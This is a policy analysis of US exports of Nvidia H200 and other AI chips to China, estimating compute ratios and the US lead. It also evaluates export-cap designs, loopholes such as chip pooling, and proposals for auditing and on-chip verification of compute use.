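| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of planned US output smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
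| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All US chip companies sell China 45% of planned output | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

*Ratios from Adamson and colleagues. Their text gives 31% for the elastic case in the last row, but only 45% reproduces their result.*

The 26% figure is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% figure assumes a rush to stockpile, like the one in 2024 when several makers of chipmaking equipment earned well over 40% of their revenue from China. The scenario in the last row is far-fetched because it requires companies such as Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their own chips, to start selling them to China.

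IFP adapted the model to the H200 in December 2025. An H200 cluster provides about 70% as much 8-bit training compute per dollar as a B300 cluster. The new version assumes that Chinese subsidies total at most $15 billion and that smugglers keep bringing some Blackwell chips into China, since those would remain illegal.

It also gives two sets of results, depending on whether American companies can make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support but H200s and Huawei's chips do not. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is 21 if these companies use 8-bit numbers and 49 if they can make full use of 4-bit numbers. Unrestricted H200 exports appear to reduce it to between 1.3 and 4.0 in the 8-bit case and between 2.1 and 6.7 in the 4-bit case. The paper's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 rather than 1.3.

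These ranges cover very large sales. To see the effect of smaller ones, we can convert IFP's assumptions to H100-equivalents at 8 bits, which gives about 13 million for American buyers and 630,000 for Chinese production:

compute ratio = 13 million ÷ (630,000 + H200s sold)

| H200s sold | Ratio with IFP's Chinese output | Ratio with Epoch AI's Huawei output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 15 |
| 89,000 | 18 | 13 |
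| 890,000 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| 3 million | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The last column replaces the 630,000 with the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make in 2026. Both columns leave out smuggling and assume that American buyers lose no chips. At the scale of actual sales, the ratio depends more on Chinese production than on the exports, but the choice of estimate for Chinese production hardly changes the ratio at three million chips.

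### IAPS's assessment of H200 sales

IAPS estimates that the January rule would allow China roughly 890,000 chips. To gauge what China could do with them, IAPS compared the chips with China's projected processing power for 2026 and with the largest American data centres, and considered how many users they could serve.

IAPS concludes that selling the full 890,000 H200s would increase China's total processing power by more than 250%, which implies a baseline of at most 356,000 H200s. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, the same sale would equal about 100% of Huawei's production that year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies own or rent a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, and the sale would add about 32% to that. The 250% figure is the hardest of the three to defend now that estimates of Chinese output have risen.

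The comparison with American data centres is also out of date. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026. By November, Epoch AI put Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The same number of H200s would now provide about a quarter of its computing power. BIS reportedly cleared slightly fewer chips, 272,000, for all of China's technology giants together, so a scenario in which one developer gets all 280,000 was always an upper limit.

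In December 2025, McGuire considered a larger sale, of three million H200s to China in 2026. He estimated that it would give China more new computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips could fill four data centres, each almost three times as powerful as the largest then in operation. Each would be less than two-thirds the size of Colossus 2 today. The head start over China's own factories is a better measure of the sale than a comparison with the largest American site, because that site keeps growing.

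### The assumptions that matter most

In the IFP models, the number of chips that reach China matters far more than whether supply is elastic. Smuggling 4% of American output lowers the ratio from 31 to 11.7, while switching to inelastic supply lowers it only slightly further, to 11.2. Smuggling has such a large effect because modeled Chinese production is so small that even a modest inflow more than doubles China's total.

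A chip's speed also depends on the number format. A B300 can perform 15,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, but only 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers. IFP assumes that 70% of American chips made in 2026 support useful 4-bit arithmetic, so using it fully would multiply American compute by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3, or 2.4. This accounts for nearly all of the difference between 21 and 49. In late 2025, industry experts told IFP that companies were not yet getting the full benefit when training models, so the lower figure was the safer one for that year.

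A compute ratio based on arithmetic understates what H200s would add for inference, which usually depends more on memory bandwidth. IFP lists median rental prices of $22.58 for an eight-chip H200 server and $41.24 for an eight-chip B300 server. At those prices, the H200 server does about 19% less 8-bit arithmetic per dollar than the B300 server, but has about 10% more memory bandwidth per dollar.

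The ratios count only one year's production, so they don't account for how long chips stay in use. Developers have used earlier generations of chips for frontier training for about four years. Over four years at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H200s could perform 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 16 times as much as in the 90-day run. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, so developers may stop using the H200 for frontier training sooner, though it would still be useful for other work. In a separate analysis, the Institute for Progress found that demand for new H200s had fallen while existing ones remained fully in use.

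Counting only new chips also overstates the American advantage in existing data centres. Adamson and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China, while their figure for new production is 31 times. If the gap in production lasts, the gap in installed capacity will gradually widen towards it.

Specifications may also overstate how well Chinese chips perform. McGuire notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing performance on paper, but that DeepSeek's researchers got only 60% of the H100's performance from it. If other Huawei chips fell short by the same proportion, measuring Chinese production by total processing performance would overstate it by about a third.

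Recent American production figures suggest a larger advantage than IFP expected. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, while IFP's assumptions imply only 2.3 to 3.4 million for the whole year. Chinese output has also exceeded IFP's forecast, so the two errors partly cancel out in the ratio.

### Why a compute ratio is not a lead in months

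It is tempting to convert the ratio into time. Multiplying a developer's compute by the efficiency with which it uses that compute gives its "effective compute". If a rival has a fifth as much as the leader, it reaches the leader's present position once its own effective compute has grown fivefold:

lead in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(annual growth in effective compute)

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Training has also become more efficient. Two years after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 outscored it with a sixth of the training compute. This suggests a rough minimum efficiency gain of about 2.4 times a year, though distillation may account for part of it. Multiplying the two rates gives about 12-fold annual growth in effective training compute.

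At that growth rate, a ratio of 21 corresponds to a US lead of 14.7 months. Selling 890,000 H200s would reduce the ratio to 8.6 and the lead to 10.4 months, while selling three million would reduce the ratio to 3.6 and the lead to 6.2 months. The calculation suggests that selling as many chips as the January rule allows would shorten the lead by about four months.

But the formula fits the existing gap poorly. China has been buying few licensed chips, yet its models trail by six or seven months, less than half the 14.7 months the formula predicts. Using the fivefold advantage in installed supercomputers instead gives eight months, which is much closer, though the match could be luck.

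The ratio compares national totals, but individual companies train the models. The American total is divided among several frontier developers and thousands of other customers. A hundred thousand H200s would reduce the national ratio only from 21 to about 18, but if one Chinese developer had them all, it could carry out the 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run. The ratio can therefore understate how much the gap between the best models narrows when chips are concentrated in one company.

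Followers also save compute by learning from leaders. They can read published research, skip experiments that others have already done, and train on the answers of better models. This would keep a Chinese developer fairly close even with a large disadvantage in chips, but it would help much less with overtaking the leaders.

A given compute advantage also provides a longer lead when the frontier moves more slowly. If training compute only doubled each year, effective compute would grow about 4.8-fold a year, and a fivefold advantage would last 12 months instead of eight. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large their 2026 training runs were, so the current growth rate is uncertain.

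Evidence about training on Chinese chips could change the estimate in either direction. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese developers could do large training runs without H200s, and imported chips would let them do more and larger ones.

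These calculations can show the direction of the effect and perhaps its rough size, a matter of months for sales in the high hundreds of thousands of chips. They are not precise enough to show that a particular shipment would make the United States lose exactly four months.

### Inference as a form of capability

Extra chips are useful even to a developer that never starts a larger training run. To generate each word or word fragment, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. An H200 holds 141 billion bytes in memory and can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second. It can therefore read 100 billion bytes of weights at most 48 times a second. Each pass can serve many users, so a chip serving 100 at once could produce up to 4,800 words or fragments per second. A faster processor would not raise that limit, so the H200's memory makes it more attractive for inference than its arithmetic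 speed suggests.

IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, or about 8,000 per chip. This theoretical figure assumes today's kind of use. If users switched to agents that generated 100 times as much text, the same chips could serve only 8 million people. But each user would get far more work out of the model, so the drop in users would not mean the chips were less valuable.

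A frontier training run requires a large, tightly connected cluster, and 5,000 H200s would not be enough. Inference capacity, however, grows with each additional chip, and by IAPS's figures the same 5,000 could serve about 40 million ordinary users. Small sales therefore pose less risk of enabling frontier training than of spreading the use of existing models, including models that a military already uses.

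How well H200s compare with newer chips is disputed. Nvidia has advertised a 30-fold inference advantage for a Blackwell system over the H200. IFP argues that the comparison used the best conditions for Blackwell and the worst for the H200, and makes three corrections:

- It divides by 2 because the test gave Blackwell the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic.
- It divides by 3.5 because the test linked the H200s in groups of eight, while the Blackwell system links 72 chips.
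- It divides by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper.

This leaves Blackwell with an advantage per dollar of about 1.7 times. The networking correction is optimistic because it assumes that Chinese buyers could connect H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told IFP that without this correction, the advantage would be 2.5 to 5 times at normal response speeds for large models that use only part of their weights for each word. Many frontier models have this design.

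The newest hardware has probably moved further ahead since then. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips, which have improved a great deal in recent systems. American companies own most of those systems, so their advantage in running agents may be growing faster than compute ratios show.

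Developers also use inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt a problem many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computation, and separate groups of chips can do it without constantly exchanging results. A Chinese company could use H200s in this way to improve a model it had already trained on other hardware, or one whose weights another developer had published.

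AI agents can also help with AI research by writing code and running experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026. IFP suggests that if AI takes over more of this research, a lead in inference compute could become the main way to keep a lead in frontier models. On that view, chips that a buyer uses only for inference could still speed up the development of its next model.

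## Capping the number of chips sold

If a rival's gain grows with the number of chips it buys, the exporting government can limit that gain by capping the number sold. A cap works even if nobody knows how the buyer uses the chips, so it can limit capability transfer, which location checks cannot do. Officials and analysts have proposed four main designs.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
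|---|---|---|
| Share of US sales (the 50% rule) | China's purchases of a chip model relative to American purchases of the same model | The total, as American purchases grow or more models qualify |
| Limit per customer (75,000 H200s) | The number of licensed chips one buyer can own | The number of buyers |
| National compute ratio (10 to 1, or 8 or 9 to 1) | The American lead in total compute | The rival's absolute amount of compute |
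| Quality pegged to the rival's own chips | The performance of each chip sold | The number of chips |

A government can combine them. BIS already applies the first and reportedly the second.

### What the 50% rule allows

The January rule sets a separate limit for each chip model. Nvidia may ship up to half as many H200s to China as American customers have bought for use in the United States. IAPS explains that the count covers sales from the model's launch to the date of the licence application, and that the exporter supplies the figures.

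Estimates of how many chips the cap allows range from about 890,000 to 2 million or more. They differ mainly in their assumptions about where Nvidia's past sales went and in which chip models they include.

CNAS starts with an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumes that American customers bought 85% of them, or 1.7 million, which puts the limit at half that number, 850,000. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more. McGuire treats all 2 million H200s as American purchases, so his limit for that model is 1 million. He adds a possible second million for the older H100, which also falls below the rule's performance ceilings. CNAS's figure rises to 2.3 million H200-equivalents if BIS licenses every newly eligible model. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) also gives "as many as 2 million", but without a calculation.

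The lower figure has better support. The 25% tariff covers only the H200 and the MI325X, so the administration has a financial reason to license those two but not the H100. It also seems unlikely that American customers bought every H200. But even the 2 million is partly a guess, because CNAS had to split a combined estimate for the H100 and H200.

The limit can also rise. IAPS expected it to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, then level off as American buyers moved to newer models. Three such quarters would have raised it from 900,000 to 1.35 million by October 2026. CNAS thought American purchases had already levelled off in January.

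AI Frontiers describes the rule as a 2 to 1 ratio and recommends 8 or 9 to 1 instead, but the two ratios measure different things. The 50% limit applies to one chip model that American companies have largely stopped buying, and they own many other kinds. Under the Institute for Progress's assumptions, American buyers would still get about 8.6 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if China bought 890,000 H200s. The rule is therefore less generous than "2 to 1" suggests, as long as it covers only old chips.

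### The limit per customer

In March 2026, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that American officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same limit. That was about half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had told Nvidia they wanted, according to PC Gamer. By May, BIS had approved about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo, two sources told Reuters in a report carried by Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). In August, James put the allowance at up to 100,000 per company, but the licence records published since mostly show 75,000.

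Washington has set limits of a similar size for buyers in friendlier countries. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as powerful as an H200, each company's allowance is equivalent to about 88,000 H200s. Both companies also had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS said it would monitor.

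A company with 75,000 H200s could still carry out a very large training run. At 40% utilisation, the time it would need to perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, is:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (75,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 16.8 million seconds, or about 195 days

The limit would therefore let one customer repeat the largest publicly known training run in a little over six months, if it used the chips for nothing else. A run at the projected current frontier of about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take more than five years, and few developers would keep a generation of chips in frontier training that long. So a cap of this size does much more to keep a customer from the current frontier than from the 2025 frontier.

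A limit per customer also does not count the chips a customer already owns, rents or buys from Huawei, and it does not limit the number of customers. At 75,000 chips each, 20 customers could have 1.5 million, so a national limit is needed as well.

The licence records suggest a third gap: a corporate group may be able to exceed the cap by buying from both Nvidia and AMD. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance and a similar number of AMD chips for its subsidiary Beijing Zitiao. Tencent got approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, and its subsidiary Orient Power Holdings for a similar number from AMD. The ride-hailing company DiDi has licences for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips. In March, officials reportedly intended to count AMD chips towards a single limit for each corporate group. BIS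 could not have approved all of these sales under that rule, so it must have dropped the idea or counted subsidiaries separately.

Either way, ByteDance and Tencent could each have about 150,000 comparable chips. That would cut the 195 days to about 97, although training one model on two manufacturers' chips would be awkward because the chips use different software.

The AMD licences also appear to conflict with the 50% rule. The three listed above cover about 225,000 chips, but CNAS's estimate of AMD's past sales implies a limit equivalent to only about 41,000 H200s. This could be because the licences include other AMD models, because AMD sold far more in the United States than CNAS estimated, or because BIS plans to apply the limit when the chips ship. The records list the orders as approved but "not shipped", so they do not show that anyone has broken the rule.

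BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to export between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia said its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The number approved is close to CNAS's estimate of the national limit, but this may be a coincidence because so many of the approved chips were AMD's.

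Beijing's own limit seems to have been much lower. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July that Chinese companies would have to tell officials how many H200s they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000.

### A national compute ratio

The third design ties chip sales to the ratio of American to Chinese total compute. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, would allow exports only while American AI data centres have at least 10 times as much compute as China's. AI Frontiers estimates that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and proposes a minimum of 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow some sales.

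The rule works like this:

allowed imports = US compute ÷ required ratio − rival's own supply

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and the rival has 1. An 8-to-1 rule lets the rival have 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 units in total, so it can import 0.25. Later the United States reaches 20 units and the rival's own supply reaches 1.5. The rival can now have 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 units, of which 1.0 can be imported. If the first 0.25 units are still running, they count towards the 1.0, so only 0.75 more can be sold.

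| Required ratio | Allowed imports at first | Allowed imports later | Rival's total later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Under the 8-to-1 rule, the rival's compute grows from 1 unit before any sales to 2.5, and the ratio never falls below 8. The rule preserves a relative lead but does not cap the rival's absolute compute. That may be enough for someone worried mainly about commercial competition, where the better model tends to win customers. It is less reassuring for someone worried that a sufficiently capable model could help design weapons or escape its developer's control, since the rival can reach that capability while still trailing by the same ratio.

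CNAS points out that American compute has historically tripled each year, so the American lead would widen if exports to China stayed fixed. In the example, a permanent limit of 0.25 units would leave the rival with 1.75 units later, and the ratio would rise to 11.4. A government that cares about absolute capability should prefer a fixed number, or use the lower of the two limits.

A ratio rule can also cancel the effect of other export controls. If the rival imports as much as the rule allows, its total is always one-eighth of American compute, whatever its own factories produce. Suppose controls on chipmaking equipment cut its own supply from 1.5 units to 1.0. The rule would then let it import 1.5 units instead of 1.0, and the controls would only have moved business from its chipmakers to American ones. That result might please supporters of exports but not most supporters of equipment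 controls.

The rule also cannot guarantee the ratio. If the rival's own supply grew to 3 units while the United States had 20, the ratio would be 6.7 even without any sales.

### Chips no better than China's own

AI Frontiers proposes combining the ratio with a limit on chip quality. Administration officials have reportedly aimed to sell chips about 18 months behind the best American ones, so the exported chips improve as fast as Nvidia's do. AI Frontiers would instead match them to the latest chip that Chinese companies can produce in commercial quantities. It excludes prototypes because otherwise a Chinese company could build a handful of very fast chips just to raise the limit.

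The H200 is too powerful to pass this test. AI Frontiers calculates that it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The gap depends on which chip is used for comparison, though, since the H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's newer 950DT.

The choice between comparing chips and comparing whole systems matters even more. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a report that White House officials, in deciding on the H200, had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which they found performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 system. But the Huawei system uses 384 chips to match the Nvidia system's 72. A government that based its export limits on system performance would therefore approve much better chips than one that compared individual chips.

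Pegging chip quality mostly makes compute more expensive. It does not limit uplift by itself, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. In the Institute for Progress's B30A example, doing so costs only about 20% more.

It might also leave American companies with little to sell. Beijing stopped some companies from buying the weaker H20 in 2025, and it has the least reason to allow in a chip that only equals Huawei's. As long as Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers, buyers would still want such a chip, but Chinese officials would decide how many they could buy.

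### Errors in the estimates

The 50% rule and the limit per customer need only the exporters' sales records, but a ratio requires an estimate of all the compute in China, which depends on factory output, smuggling and how long old chips stay in use. AI Frontiers acknowledges that published figures differ widely, such as the estimates of 200,000 and 800,000 for Huawei's output in 2025.

The formula subtracts the rival's own supply, so an error in estimating that supply changes the allowed sales by the same amount. If officials failed to count 600,000 Huawei chips, each with 80% of an H100's processing performance, the rule would let Nvidia sell about 480,000 too many H200s.

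The definition of the ratio can matter more than any of these counts. The Institute for Progress's figures give the United States about 21 times as much compute as China in chips made during 2026, and an 8-to-1 rule applied to those chips would allow the sale of roughly a million H200s. But a 2025 estimate put the American advantage in AI supercomputers already in operation at only about 5 to 1, which would allow no sales under the same rule. AI Frontiers defines the ratio by installed compute, so its own estimate of between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 looks high. The law would also have to specify which country's total includes the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in third countries.

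Moolenaar suggests that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that the agencies are poorly suited to such commercial research, and that a wrong estimate would let through or block a whole year's orders. The effects would outlast that year because chips work for several years. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered China before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

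AI Frontiers proposes that officials decide in advance which error would be worse. They should choose a cautious ratio if selling too many chips is the bigger danger, or a looser one if losing American sales is. BIS could also release the allowance in quarterly installments, so that a bad estimate would affect only a quarter of the year's orders.

A ratio based on installed chips also partly corrects itself. If BIS allows 200,000 chips too many this year and then improves its estimate, the extra chips count as part of China's stock next year and reduce the next allowance by the same number. This works only if the next allowance is at least that large, and the buyer can train models on the extra chips in the meantime. Still, errors need not accumulate, which is an advantage over a fixed annual quota.

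### Pressure to raise the cap

Even an accurate cap is useful only if the government keeps it. CNAS predicts that American chipmakers will use the H200 decision to push for sales of more advanced chips. Nvidia had already asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times.

The 50% formula would make such a concession very large, because it can allow far more sales of a new chip that American companies are buying in bulk than of an old one. McGuire calculates that if BIS applied the formula to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, China could buy 2.5 million. He estimates that this would increase the compute China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. Each GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H200, so these chips would equal some 6 million H200s, around seven times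 what CNAS thinks the rule allows now.

Nvidia now says it accepts limits on the types and quantities of chips sold abroad. In its 30 November announcement, the company added that these limits would change over time, CBS News reported. In written remarks for the December hearing, Jensen Huang agreed that national security requires some limits on sales but opposed a complete ban, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

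These statements commit Nvidia to very little. Neither report includes a number, and limits that change over time can go up. Nvidia had also stopped shipping Hopper chips to China two weeks earlier, so it gave up no current sales by accepting a cap. In January it had already told the Associated Press, in a statement carried by The Republic, that offering the H200 to customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance". The announcement may make it harder for the company to oppose quantity limits in principle, but it can still argue about their size.

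Congress could protect a cap by writing it into law, since regulations are easier to undo. The Trump administration, for example, rescinded the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. The AI Overwatch Act would put a partial limit into law by temporarily blocking Blackwell-class chips. If the law set the cap as a ratio, companies would have no annual quota to lobby over, but they would have a strong reason to lobby over the estimates used to calculate the ratio.

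Some critics oppose capped sales too. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that legal H200s add to those China smuggles (FDD, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that sales only give it "a big boost during that time" (quoted in The Korea Times). Anthropic has a commercial interest in opposing sales because it competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in allowing them.

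A low cap addresses most of this, because selling few chips would give only a small boost. But it also weakens the reason for selling. Huang argues that sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Selling 89,000 H200s seems unlikely to achieve that when Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million Ascends in the same year. Selling 890,000 might, but the rough calculation from compute ratios suggests this would shorten the American lead by about four months. A cap would have to be high enough to influence Chinese developers but too low to help them much, and nobody has shown that such a number exists.

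### What on-chip checks add

BIS can enforce a national cap without on-chip verification, because counting the chips sold doesn't require knowing what happens in Chinese data centres. Before the chips go to China, they pass through an American laboratory, where officials can count them and compare the total with the exporter's records. Once the limit is reached, BIS stops issuing licences.

On-chip checks become useful when the cap applies to chips in use. Under a cap on shipments, the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong count as sold, although they add nothing to China's compute until someone switches them on. If each chip regularly answered a server's request with a signed message, BIS could see how many were running and when new ones started.

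BIS could not treat a chip as retired just because it went offline. An owner who wanted room for more imports could disconnect old chips from the network and claim to have scrapped them. BIS would have to count every chip as active until an inspector saw it destroyed or the owner sent it back.

Location checks could also improve the estimates used in a ratio rule. ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of China's compute comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled or rented. The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain, and checks could narrow the range, though only for chips with the necessary firmware. They would not help measure Huawei's output, because its chips do not respond to American servers. Under a ratio rule, if BIS discovered more smuggled chips than it had assumed, it would have to cut licensed sales by the same amount. If checks kept smuggled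 chips out, it could allow more licensed sales. Nvidia would then have a direct financial interest in stopping smugglers.

The limit per customer needs verification most, because customers can get round it by pooling their chips. CNAS warns that a company in China can easily pass chips to another after import, and gives the example of Huawei, which probably used a company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly 3 million chips made by TSMC. Ten approved buyers with 75,000 H200s each could pool them for one developer, which could then perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under three weeks if it could connect them all.

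Location checks would detect this if the chips moved far enough, for example from a licensed data centre in Shanghai to Inner Mongolia. But an accuracy of about 100 km is too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same city, and even that would require landmark servers inside China, which Beijing would have to permit. The proposal in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together might work better, since it could show that chips from several licences had ended up in one cluster. Fleet Intelligence cannot currently do any of this on the H200, because it does not support attestation on Hopper chips.

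Buyers can also pool chips without moving them. One company could rent its 75,000 H200s to another that already has 75,000 of its own. The second company could use the rented chips for experiments, for customers or for generating training data, and keep its own for the main training run. Every chip would stay at its licensed address and still belong to its licensed owner. BIS would have to know who was using each chip to discover the arrangement.

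## Accounting for the computation that sold chips perform

A volume cap limits how many chips a rival has, but it doesn't show BIS what the buyers do with them. Compute accounting would fill part of that gap by measuring and reporting how much computation a set of chips performed, for whom and, where possible, of what kind. A licence could then set conditions on use as well as quantity, such as requiring a buyer to report every training run above a certain size.

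The amount of computation is the easiest thing to establish, because it depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Finding out who the computation was for requires customer records. It is hardest to tell whether the chips were training a model, running one or doing something else, because these tasks share much of the same arithmetic.

### Auditing a cloud company's records

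Avellar and Grunewald describe a version that needs no new hardware. Their "compute provisioning audit" is for cloud companies that rent out American chips, and it has four steps:

1. The company collects its allocation logs, which show which chips each customer had and when. It adds its billing records and any measurements of utilisation or power draw.
2. For each of a customer's jobs, it multiplies the chips' peak speed, utilisation, running time and number. If it has not measured utilisation, it assumes a standard figure or estimates one from power consumption.
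3. It adds up the customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends each customer's total to BIS or an approved auditor, with the records behind it.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 20,000 H200s for six months (15.8 million seconds) and uses them at 40% utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, they perform:

9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 15.8 million × 20,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

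This is above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold above which an American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a training run. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. About 1,600 H200s could exceed that threshold in six months. Both rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and neither came with an independent way to check them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

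The total depends heavily on utilisation, which outsiders cannot easily check. At 30% utilisation, the same chips perform 9.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a developer could report a total below the threshold by understating its utilisation a little. The number format matters even more, since using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would bring the total to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Chip-hours are firmer evidence. Twenty thousand chips supply 87.6 million chip-hours in six months, so an auditor who has counted the chips knows that the company's records should not show more than that.

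A customer's total computation also sets only an upper limit on the size of any training run done on those chips. A total below 10<sup>26</sup> operations rules out a run of that size, but a higher total may come from one large run, a hundred experiments, or no training at all.

A developer can also divide its work among cloud companies. If it rents a third of the 20,000 chips from each of three companies, each records about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so none has anything to report. Someone has to add the totals together, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform on which cloud companies share usage figures, much as banks share information about suspected fraud. The platform would also have to combine the usage of a corporate group's subsidiaries.

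Splitting a single training run across three sites is harder than running a separate project at each, because the chips have to exchange results over slower links. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is 75 times larger, with 750 billion parameters, but the methods for training across sites are improving quickly.

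Audits of this kind work best when the cloud company and its customer are separate firms with opposing interests, since a company that understates a customer's usage on the bill loses money. This check is absent when a company trains models on its own chips. Alibaba and ByteDance both develop models, so they would be reporting on themselves for much of their computation.

### Records that the chips sign

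Evidence from the chip itself would depend less on the owner's honesty. Nvidia's H100, from the same generation as the H200, already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power and traffic with other chips, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. The chip would read these counters at regular intervals and sign the readings together with a fresh random number from the auditor, as in a location check. BIS could then add up the records from thousands of chips and see whether any were missing.

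The signature would not prove that the counter was right. Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but also the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access them. Rahman and Tajdari write that a trustworthy system would need counter readings that the owner cannot tamper with, a signed channel to the auditor, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

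A stronger design adds a separate security processor, which sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that goes in and out. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the methods that need more research, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. On that schedule, the H200s that China bought in 2026 would be too old for most frontier training before such a system covered them.

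Better counters also would not show who had rented a chip. The chip does not record this, so auditors would still need the cloud company's logs.

### From Shavit's proposal to current tools

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an early system for monitoring training runs. As Ansari describes it, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the snapshot changes. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later check the logs from a sample of chips against the developer's account of how it trained the model. Repeating part of the training as described should produce matching weights.

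Engineers have since built some of the parts. The H100 can attest to which firmware it is running, and it can run programs in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. As of April 2025, this protection did not cover work spread over several chips, as all frontier training is. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. The protocols for checking a training record are still at the research stage. Progress has been faster on recognising training from the outside, whereas Shavit's design relies on developers to declare it.

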